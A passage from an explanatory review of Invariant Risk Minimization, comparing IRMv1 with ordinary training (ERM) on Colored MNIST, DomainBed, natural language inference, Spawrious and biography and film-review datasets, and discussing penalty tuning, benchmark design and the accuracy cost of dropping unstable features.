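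In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared both methods with IRMv1 on the full Colored MNIST dataset. Nearly all the methods they tested lost accuracy when the hidden layers were wider than the usual 390 units. Beyond about 800 units, Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and a method of their own held up best. But at the usual width, the Bayesian and sparse methods were less than one percentage point ahead of IRMv1.

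### The conflict between risk and penalty

IRMv1 can be hard to optimise even when the network has not memorised anything, because a step that lowers the risk often raises the penalty. In the two-bit model, this conflict traps training near the zero predictor if λ is large from the start. Training that starts from the ERM predictor can instead follow a downhill path to the shape predictor. The result therefore depends heavily on where training starts and when the penalty is turned on.

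A warm-up with ordinary training avoids the trap, but the order in which Lin and colleagues saw networks learn suggests that the length of the warm-up matters too. If the penalty starts before the network has learned shape, it may block the stable feature along with the unstable one, but by the time the network has memorised the labels, there is almost no penalty left to reduce.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) proposes a better starting point. The method trains in several rounds, each designed so that features from earlier rounds don't help, and then trains one network to represent all the features found. IRMv1 can start from this network and select among its features instead of having to discover the stable ones under a heavy penalty. The selection still depends on how clearly the training environments distinguish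 stable features from unstable ones.

Chen and colleagues change the optimiser rather than the starting point. They treat the risk and the penalty as separate objectives and look for a *Pareto optimal* solution, meaning that no change would improve one objective without worsening another. Their optimiser, PAIR, adapts to the conflict between the objectives during training, whereas a fixed λ sets their relative importance in advance. PAIR cannot prevent memorisation, because a network with zero training loss minimises both objectives, so they no longer conflict.

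Batch size also matters. Most experiments on Colored MNIST followed the original code and used all 50,000 training images at every step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues repeated them with batches of 1,024. They measured average accuracy over 19 test environments, in which colour disagreed with the label 5% to 95% of the time, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments.

| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, small batches | Gap, all images | Gap, small batches |
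|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| IRMv1 with a trained classifier | 65.4% | 68.4% | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Game between environments | 65.7% | 67.7% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 68.7% | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7% | 68.8% | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Small batches improved all seven methods in the study, by 1.4 points on average, even though they make the penalty estimate noisier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to this randomness, which helps training escape poor local minima. Three techniques designed to improve training with large batches helped less. With small batches, the seven methods were within 1.1 points of each other, so some of the differences reported between them may have come from batch size.

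### Choosing λ

Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ, although the choice is often critical. The usual approach is to compare settings on held-out examples from the training environments, but this favours predictors that rely on the unstable feature. In Colored MNIST, a colour predictor is right on 85% of such examples and a shape predictor on 75%.

Holding out a whole environment does not help here either. If we train where colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time and validate where it disagrees 20% of the time, predicting from colour still gives 80% validation accuracy, compared with 75% for predicting from digit shape. If there are only two environments, holding one out also leaves a single environment for training, so the penalty has no differences between environments to measure.

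A low training objective does not reliably indicate a low test loss either. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the original Colored MNIST task with squared loss and computed the IRMv1 objective for all of them with λ = 1,000,000. The network with the lowest objective had a clearly higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0.

Bae and colleagues stop training their meta-learning method when the standard deviation of the validation losses across the training environments falls below a threshold. This rule needs no test data, but someone has to choose the threshold. Agreement between environments is also not enough on its own, because the zero predictor has the same loss in every environment of the two-bit model.

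Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRMv1 networks with random settings and used the test environment to help choose among them, selecting the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, which Kamath and colleagues say gave IRMv1 a significant advantage. The published accuracy therefore shows what IRMv1 can achieve when someone already knows how the data will change, not what a user without that knowledge should expect.

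Tuning on a single test environment can also select the wrong model. When Zhang and colleagues trained on all images at once, the game between environments beat IRMv1 in the standard test environment, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. IRMv1 was better where colour disagreed less than 40% of the time. Testing in a range of environments exposes such differences, but that range is easy to create only for synthetic data. Most applications have no labelled data from the new conditions before deployment, and if they did, those data could be used as another training environment.

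## Does it outperform ordinary training in experiments?

IRMv1 usually beats ERM when researchers construct the environments and make an unstable feature's correlation with the label reverse at test time. When the environments come from real differences between data sources, its advantage over a well-tuned ERM has mostly disappeared. This difference explains most of the disagreement between published results, and how carefully each study tuned the two methods explains much of the rest.

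### Correlations that researchers added

The original Colored MNIST experiment is the best-known success. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported the average accuracy.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape predictor | 75% | 75% |

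The greyscale network cannot see colour, so it shows what this kind of network can achieve from shape alone. IRMv1's test accuracy was about 6 points lower. Its accuracy also fell by 4 points between training and test, compared with half a point for the greyscale network, which suggests that IRMv1 still made some use of colour. How often the label was 1 at each output score varied less across environments for IRMv1 than for ERM, but it still differed at extreme scores, where there were few examples to learn from. IRMv1's test accuracy of 66.9% is optimistic because its settings were chosen partly using results from the test environment.

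IRMv1's advantage in the simulated regressions is more reliable because "Invariant Risk Minimization" chose λ using one of the three training environments. IRMv1 outperformed ERM in all eight versions of the problem, which differed in whether hidden variables affected the data, whether the inputs were mixed together, and which noise varied. In most cases, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

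Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied how much colour's error rate differed between the training environments of Colored MNIST. They kept its average at 20%, so that colour always predicted the label better than shape. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the rates differed, and did better than chance once they were 5 points apart (17.5% and 22.5%). As the difference grew, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a greyscale network.

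Choe and colleagues then made shape unstable too, by giving the two training environments different amounts of label noise. Colour's error rates stayed at 10% and 20%. IRMv1 still worked when the difference in label noise was small, with 70.4% test accuracy when the noise rates were 5 points apart, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. At 10 points apart, shape varied as much as colour, and accuracy was close to 50%. At larger differences, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour, and its accuracy fell towards ERM's. IRMv1 therefore relies more on whichever feature varies less in training. If annotators in two hospitals label scans with different levels of care, a model trained with the penalty may rely more on a shortcut than on the symptoms of the disease.

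The same approach works on text. Choe and colleagues took sentences labelled as positive or negative, flipped a quarter of the labels, and changed the punctuation. They paired full stops with positive labels and exclamation marks with negative ones in 80% of sentences in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. The model averaged the word vectors in each sentence. ERM reached 30.4% test accuracy and IRMv1 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.5% of a model trained without the added punctuation. These numbers look low because of the flipped labels. This kind of model gets about 80% of the original labels right, which would match only about 65% of the noisy ones.

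### Seven image datasets with equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four inventors, published a much less favourable comparison. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software testbed that initially covered nine methods and seven image datasets. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the others, and measured accuracy in the hidden one. They tried every method with 20 random settings for each hidden environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

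They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the one left out.
- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test environment.

They do not consider the third rule a valid way to compare methods, because a real user has no data from the test environment. To limit the advantage this data gives, they allowed each method only one evaluation on the test environment per setting and did not allow early stopping. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the first and third rules.

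| Dataset | What varies | ERM, training data | IRM, training data | ERM, test data | IRM, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or cartoon | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
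| Office-Home | Style | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | Style | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

When models were selected on training data, IRM averaged one point below ERM, mostly because of DomainNet. Averages were lower under the second selection rule, at 63.8% for ERM and 62.9% for IRM. IRM came out ahead only when models were selected using the test environment, and that lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, as ERM averaged 1.8 points higher on the other six datasets. None of the other seven methods clearly beat ERM either.

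Both methods score near chance on Colored MNIST under the first rule because the scores average three very different tests. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments, and *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) points out that standard methods fail only when the 10% environment, where the correlation is reversed, is held out for testing. In that case ERM follows colour and gets about 10%. When either of the other two is held out, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour is nearly useless overall and ERM relies on shape, which gives about 75%. This rough estimate gives an average of 53%, close to the 52% that ERM scored.

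The same paper shows that ordinary methods depend heavily on the choice of training environments. Adding an environment where colour matched the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst environment and the rest, but the gap was much smaller when the added environment had a 20% match instead.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the environment affects the true relation between image and label. In the others, the style of the images changes, but a drawing of a dog is still labelled as a dog. This is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as data accumulate, so the two should perform roughly equally. That does not explain why IRM scored more than five points below ERM on DomainNet.

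ERM was also a stronger baseline here than in most earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, ResNet-50, and on the five photographic and drawn datasets they randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images. On PACS, their ERM reached 85.7% accuracy, against a previous best of 84.5% for any method. They describe these image changes as a way to remove features, since a network that sees every object in many colours learns to rely less on colour. The changes may therefore have left less for IRM's penalty to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

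Pretraining also complicates the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, although the test environment is supposed to be unseen. A network that learned from similar images during pretraining may do well in the test environment without having learned anything stable from the training environments.

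### Artificial and natural shortcuts in language

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested both kinds of correlation on one task, natural language inference, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation are often labelled as contradictions, for example, and pairs that share many words are often labelled as implications.

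The experiments began with a toy problem using strings of letters and moved towards realistic data. The table shows results on test examples where following the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Data and shortcut | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, added letter | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences, added marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, clues in the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |
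| Real sentences, shared words (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

In the second experiment, the researchers put one of three artificial markers before the second sentence. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They started from a pretrained BERT model and mostly used its recommended settings. A model trained without markers scored 88.9% on the same test, so IRMv1 recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost. ERM did far better than on Colored MNIST because the sentences predict the label about 90% of the time and the marker only 80% on average, so using the sentences improves training accuracy. By contrast, in the toy experiment and Colored MNIST, the researchers had added enough label noise to make the shortcut the better predictor.

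The last two experiments used natural shortcuts, but the researchers still had to construct the environments. For clues in the second sentence, they trained a separate model that could read only that sentence. They sorted the examples into those where this model was confidently right, confidently wrong, or unsure. They sampled from these groups to build two environments, in which the shortcut was right in 70% and 90% of the confident cases. This requires knowing the shortcut in advance, which removes one of IRM's main attractions.

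IRMv1 gained little on natural shortcuts and did worse on some other examples. For clues in the second sentence, it gained 2.5 points where the shortcut was wrong, but lost 6.0 points where the shortcut was right and 1.8 points where there was no clear shortcut. For shared words, it gained 1.5 points, less than the 3.9-point standard deviation between its runs. Human annotators agreed less often on the examples with misleading clues, so part of the remaining error may come from unclear labels, which no training method could correct.

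The gains also did not carry over to two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose shortcuts. In experiments by Dranker and colleagues, IRMv1 matched ERM on one and did worse on the other, perhaps because these tests involve different shortcuts from those that varied in training.

Dranker and colleagues found that IRMv1 tended to beat ERM when many training examples contained the shortcut, the shortcut strongly predicted the label, and there was a lot of data. When the shortcut was shared words, for example, IRMv1 beat ERM only at the largest data size they tested. In smaller samples, some IRMv1 runs collapsed to almost random answers, even on the training data. A user could detect and discard such runs without test data, but Dranker and colleagues kept them in their results.

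### Comparisons from 2026

More recent experiments show a similar split. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared several methods on constructed image tests, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs and a search over 20 random settings. They used Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures in which each breed's backgrounds change between training and testing. In the easy version, one background replaces another, while the hard version uses several at once. The table includes accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and background (or colour).

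| Test | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 65.1% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 89.2% | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 35.2% |

IRM's advantage in the first three results may come partly from its sampling rather than its penalty. ERM drew its training images at random, while IRM drew equally from each environment. On Waterbirds, four quite different methods with the same balanced sampling as IRM had worst-group accuracies between 84.7% and 85.6%, slightly above IRM's, so the sampling may explain much of the difference from ERM. It cannot explain the whole difference on Colored MNIST, because one of those four methods averaged only 35% there.

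The hard version of Spawrious is an important test because its changing backgrounds hurt ERM, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 55%. IRM was designed for this kind of problem, yet it scored almost 20 points lower than ERM.

Two applied studies from January 2026 report gains for IRM, but neither compares it with an ERM model given the same tuning. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used surface measurements to predict a damaging vibration of the drill bit. They treated each well as an environment, training on six wells and testing on three others from different fields. IRM's error was 12%, 7% and 7% lower than the baseline's on the three test wells, an average of about 8%. A method that trains features not to reveal which well the data came from reduced error by about 10% on average.

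Yahia and colleagues tuned the number of layers and the regularisation strength on the feature-hiding method, then used the same settings for IRM and the baseline. They also tried five penalty weights for IRM. The IRM network had several extra layers for turning features into predictions, while the baseline had a single output unit. The 8% could come from any of these differences as well as from the penalty.

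As a simple alternative to IRM, the same study tested retraining part of the baseline on the first 10% of labelled data from each new well. This lowered the baseline's error to 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100 on the three wells, compared with 0.120, 0.080 and 0.100 for IRM. Retraining took about a minute and a half, but it requires a sensor at the bottom of the new well, an expense the model was meant to avoid.

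*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to online shopping. It treated each type of behaviour, such as viewing a product, adding it to a cart or buying it, as an environment, and tried to predict purchases. The penalty names are confusing because, according to the paper's formulas, IRM-V2 fixes the classifier at 1, as IRMv1 does, while IRM-V1 also trains the classifier. The table shows how often a user's held-out purchase appeared among the top ten recommendations.

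| Shopping site | No penalty | Gradient penalty, classifier fixed | Gradient penalty, classifier trained | REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 13.2% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| TMall | 13.6% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Beibei | 8.7% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.2% |

Cai and colleagues chose REx, which penalises differences in risk, for their final system. The fixed-classifier version of IRM helped slightly on two sites and hurt on TMall. The test purchases came from the same users and sites as the training data, so these results are not evidence about new environments. They suggest that an invariance penalty can help a model combine noisy sources, which is a different benefit from the one IRM is designed to provide. The comparison is an ablation, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of their own system, and it includes no separately tuned ERM model.

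The pretrained networks in these experiments, ResNet-50 and BERT, are small by current standards. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also used BERT in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether IRM would help the largest models, which learn from much more varied data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, criticises a trend of assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. He argues that some critical uses need models that are more robust to spurious correlations.

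### Can the benchmarks reward invariance?

ERM may do well on natural benchmarks because of which benchmarks were chosen. On many of them, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy at test, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. This is surprising if spurious correlations are a serious problem, because a model that gained training accuracy from an unstable feature should lose accuracy when that feature no longer predicts the label.

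Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the datasets. Domain generalisation benchmarks are supposed to test whether models can cope with changing spurious correlations, but the researchers argue that in many popular ones those correlations don't change in a way that harms accuracy at test. If so, a method gains nothing on these benchmarks by dropping unstable features, and ERM's success on them is little evidence of how it would handle a harmful change.

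In the Colored MNIST training data, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average, and a rule based on shape 75%. If the test set were changed so that colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time, colour would still be an unstable feature, but the colour rule would be 80% accurate and the shape rule 75%. The model with the higher training accuracy would then also have the higher test accuracy. If colour disagreed 40% of the time instead, the shape rule would be more accurate, at 75% against 60%. Relying on the invariant feature can improve test accuracy only if colour's error rate at test exceeds 25%, the error rate of shape.

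Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, find that a benchmark is a reliable test when the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training distribution. They also show that training and test accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation on benchmarks with such a reversal.

The opposing view is that the benchmarks are realistic and harmful reversals are uncommon. On this view, accuracy on the line reflects how real shifts behave, and a practitioner who expects ordinary changes in lighting, style or location should use ERM. Some benchmark designers even try to avoid changes in the relation between image and label. They have good reason to, because if the correct label for the same image changes unpredictably between environments, no method can learn it from the training data. Zhang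 et al. (2023), in *NICO++*, present their dataset as superior because it has the largest change in the images and the smallest change in that relation among the nine datasets they compare. The other eight include two from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, respond that an average over a varied test set can hide harmful reversals. Suppose colour matches the label in 95% of images in one part of a test set and 10% in another, and the first part is four times as large. The colour rule is then right 78% of the time overall and appears to beat the shape rule, which is right 75% of the time, but in the smaller part the colour rule is right only 10% of the time.

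OODSelect, a method from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, searches existing benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher training accuracy have lower test accuracy. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. They report that the groups are semantically coherent, which makes it less likely that the examples have nothing in common except that better models get them wrong. If such a group corresponds to one hospital or one kind of patient, a model with good average accuracy could still do badly for those patients.

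The two sides are partly answering different questions. A benchmark without harmful reversals is a poor test of whether IRM can remove unstable features, but it is still relevant to someone who expects changes like those in the benchmark after deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already questioned their own datasets in 2020, saying that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

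Faulty benchmarks can explain why IRM often ties with ERM, but not its clear losses. Even if dropping unstable features does not help on a dataset, IRM need not score five points below ERM, as it did on DomainNet. On the hard version of Spawrious, the change of background did harm ERM, and IRM still did worse. In such cases, IRM's optimisation difficulties and its dependence on the choice of environments are more likely causes.

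## When does removing unstable features cost accuracy?

An unstable feature still predicts the label wherever its correlation holds, so removing it means accepting some loss of accuracy there. IRMv1 can also lose accuracy because its penalty weakens stable features, or because the model is too simple to express any useful invariant relation. These losses have different remedies but occur together in experiments, so it helps to calculate each one separately first.

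### The signal an invariant predictor gives up

In the two-bit model with 25% label noise, predicting from colour is more accurate than predicting from shape when β is below 0.25. The last column of the table is for a rule that is given β and uses the more reliable feature, reversing colour's prediction if β is above 0.5.

| β | Follow shape | Follow colour | Best rule that knows β |
|---|---|---|---|
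| 0.10 | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 10% | 90% |

At β = 0.9, the shape rule beats the colour rule by 65 percentage points, but it is 15 points worse than a colour rule adjusted for the reversed correlation. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) points out that a stable predictor is unlikely to be the best one in any given environment, and proposes a way to recover some of the lost signal.

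When β is between 0.25 and 0.75, accuracy doesn't measure everything lost by removing colour. Colour never changes the best guess in this range, but it affects how confident that guess should be. At β = 0.3, the best prediction from both features has a loss of 0.328, compared with 0.375 for shape alone.

Gu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for cows and camels. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies. Ignoring it is the best choice if the match falls to 0%, but can reduce predictive power wherever the match stays above 50%.

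In language, a word that acts as a shortcut can also be part of the meaning. He He, a co-author of the natural language inference study by Dranker and colleagues, gives examples in slides for the AKBC conference. Replacing one director's name with another in a film review leaves its sentiment unchanged, so a model can ignore the name. But "I love dogs" and "I don't love dogs" differ only by a negation, and models often use negation words as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. In principle, Φ could keep the negation's role in the sentence and discard its separate correlation with the label, but a simpler model may be unable to discard one without the other.

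Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation fails. Suppose a fraction q of future cases come from an environment with β = 0.9, and the rest resemble the training data, where colour is right 85% of the time. The colour rule then has an accuracy of 0.85 − 0.75q, which falls below 75% once q exceeds 13%. In general, dropping a feature pays if

q > cost / (cost + gain),

where the cost is the accuracy lost when the correlation holds and the gain is the accuracy saved when it reverses.

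IRMv1 improves average accuracy over ERM only if the color correlation reverses more than 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the ideal shape rule. This threshold comes from the Colored MNIST results that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, in which IRMv1 was 16.6 points less accurate than ERM in training and 49.8 points more accurate at test, where the correlation was reversed. Their IRMv1 networks were less accurate than the shape rule both in training and at test.

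### Stable features that the penalty weakens

One reason for such a shortfall is that real stable features are rarely exactly stable. Differences in label noise can push the predictor towards zero at large λ, just as sampling error can, but more data will not remove them. Suppose shape is the only input, and the label noise is 20% in one environment and 30% in the other. The best multiple of shape is then 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and ordinary training settles on 0.5. For the predictor c·shape, the IRMv1 objective is

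1 − c + c² + λ[2c²(c − 0.5)² + 0.02c²].

The best value of c stays close to 0.5 until λ reaches 50. Above 50, it drops abruptly to about 0.02, and the average loss rises from 0.375 to about 0.49.

Noise rates of 24% and 26% raise the threshold to 1,250, which is still well below the default of 10,000 in the Colored MNIST code. That default suits Colored MNIST because both training environments have exactly the same label noise. With a single binary feature, shrinkage doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so accuracy stays at 75%. With many features, the penalty can shrink some more than others and change the signs of some predictions. A smaller λ reduces any loss of accuracy but leaves more of the unstable features in place.

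### When the model has no useful invariant predictor

The penalty can also remove a useful feature when nothing in the data is spurious. Suppose Y = X² exactly, with X uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 0 and 2 in the other. If Φ can be any function, exact IRM finds Ŷ = X² and makes no errors.

Now suppose the model can only multiply X by a number c. The best c in each environment is E[X³]/E[X²], which is 0.75 in the first and 1.5 in the second, so only c = 0 satisfies the constraint in both. ERM gives 1.35X, which has a mean squared error of 0.13 in the first environment and 0.23 in the second. The zero predictor has errors of 0.20 and 3.20.

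Adding an intercept does not help. Apart from the zero predictor, the only straight line that passes the scalar test in both environments is approximately Ŷ = 0.35 − 0.22X. It slopes downwards although Y increases with X, and scalar IRM selects it because its risk is slightly lower than the zero predictor's.

Only the distribution of X differs between the two environments, so this is covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the best OOD predictor under covariate shift is the average label given all the inputs, so no feature needs to be removed. A linear model misses this predictor because the average label is not a linear function of X. Giving the model X² as an input would solve this problem, but adding environments or changing λ would not.

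### The price in nine text experiments

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues measured both the benefit of removing unstable features and the accuracy lost. They froze the weights of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, and trained only a linear layer on its 768 output features. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had the same features and trained the same parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. Some of IRMv1's losses could still come from the limits of a linear layer.

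The researchers predicted whether Amazon users found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **A word that depends on the label.** They flipped 20% of the training labels, then inserted a neutral word, such as "pine" or "ash", before common words like "the". The inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never at test.
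- **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always at test.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing but chose which examples to keep. For films, long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, while the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers.

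The table gives accuracy in per cent for ERM and then IRMv1. The last column gives the break-even share, calculated from these accuracies. If the shortcut reverses in more than this share of cases, IRMv1 has the higher overall accuracy.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Shortcut holds | Shortcut reverses | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word depends on label | Books | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 | 9% |
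| Word depends on label | News | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 10% |
| Word depends on label | Films | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 | 4% |
| Hidden common cause | Books | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 | 21% |
| Hidden common cause | News | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 20% |
| Hidden common cause | Films | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 | 24% |
| Selection | Books | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 | 24% |
| Selection | News | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 36% |
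| Selection | Films | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 | 14% |

Compared with ERM, IRMv1 lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy when the shortcut held and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 when it reversed. How often the shortcut must reverse for IRMv1 to match ERM's average accuracy therefore depends on the dataset. This break-even frequency is lowest where ERM's accuracy fell sharply under reversal. It is highest for news articles selected by length, where ERM was still right 75.6% of the time when length was misleading, presumably because an article's words usually reveal its topic.

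Mixing normal and reversed cases has the same effect as weakening the correlation. Suppose the inserted word agreed with the label in 80% of the ordinary book reviews, the same as the training average. Reversing it in 9% of cases would then lower its agreement to about 73%. IRMv1 would have the higher accuracy anywhere below that level, so the correlation would only have to weaken a little for IRMv1 to do better.

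These break-evens are probably biased in IRMv1's favour, because the researchers chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on reversed data. The results for shortcuts created by a hidden common cause are also uncertain. In the experiments used to choose λ, ERM was more accurate on these shortcuts than every version of IRMv1, in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise. The caption nevertheless states that IRM always won, and the paper does not explain why these results differ from its main ones.

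In the same tuning experiments, whether IRMv1 beat ERM on reversed cases depended on the added label noise. When the inserted word depended on the label and the researchers flipped no news labels, ERM classified 80.7% of reversed cases correctly and IRMv1 with λ = 100 classified 73.3%. With 20% of labels flipped, ERM fell to 41.0% while IRMv1 reached 80.2%. Without the noise, the text predicted the topic so well that ERM relied much less on the inserted word, and the penalty lowered accuracy even when the shortcut reversed.

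### Biographies and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession, using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with both. They trained classifiers to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. They chose biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Every test biography went against the pattern, such as that of a male nurse or a female physician.

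Across ten pairs of professions, test accuracy averaged 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1. The improvement was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for those with very different ones (58.4% to 85.3%). Similar biographies give a classifier fewer clues about profession, so it is more likely to rely on gender as a shortcut. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

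The correlation with gender was natural, but its variation between environments and its complete reversal were artificial. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender competitive with the other clues. In a separate test with six professions, ERM was 70.6% accurate even with the gender pattern reversed, but this was a single run without an IRM comparison. The paper gives no accuracies for the ten pairs when the usual gender pattern holds, so we cannot calculate a break-even point for them.

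A test with actor names shows the cost more clearly. The researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, using Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% in the other. They tested three versions of each review, one unchanged, one with the matching name and one with the misleading name.

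| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Unchanged reviews contain no inserted name, so ignoring the inserted names cannot explain most of the 4.3-point loss on them. The penalty must also have weakened the model's use of other clues to sentiment. On a future mix of unchanged reviews and reviews with misleading names, IRMv1 would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 31% had misleading names. If every review had an inserted name, the name would have to be misleading about 60% of the time.

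The researchers measured sensitivity to the shortcut as accuracy on unchanged reviews minus accuracy on reviews with the misleading name. They calculated this difference separately for positive and negative reviews, then averaged the two. The OOD accuracy in the next table pools all three versions of the test reviews.

| Method | OOD accuracy | Average sensitivity | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
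|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 |
| IRMv1, λ = 50 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 |
| IRMv1, λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.124 | −0.001 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 | 0.148 | −0.051 |

Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut the average sensitivity from 0.146 to 0.049 but lowered OOD accuracy from 0.745 to 0.704. The last part of the fall in sensitivity is misleading because, at λ = 100, inserting Adam Sandler's name into positive reviews made the model more accurate, and this negative difference partly cancelled the positive one for negative reviews. Both differences were larger in magnitude at λ = 100 than at λ = 75, so the final increase in λ made the model more sensitive to the names, and it also lowered accuracy.

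The best λ also depends on how common the shortcut is. With names inserted into 10% of training reviews, λ = 10 gave the highest OOD accuracy. At 25%, λ = 25 and λ = 50 were best, and λ = 50 reduced average sensitivity from 0.291 under ERM to 0.115 while raising accuracy by about one point.

### Do causal features travel better?

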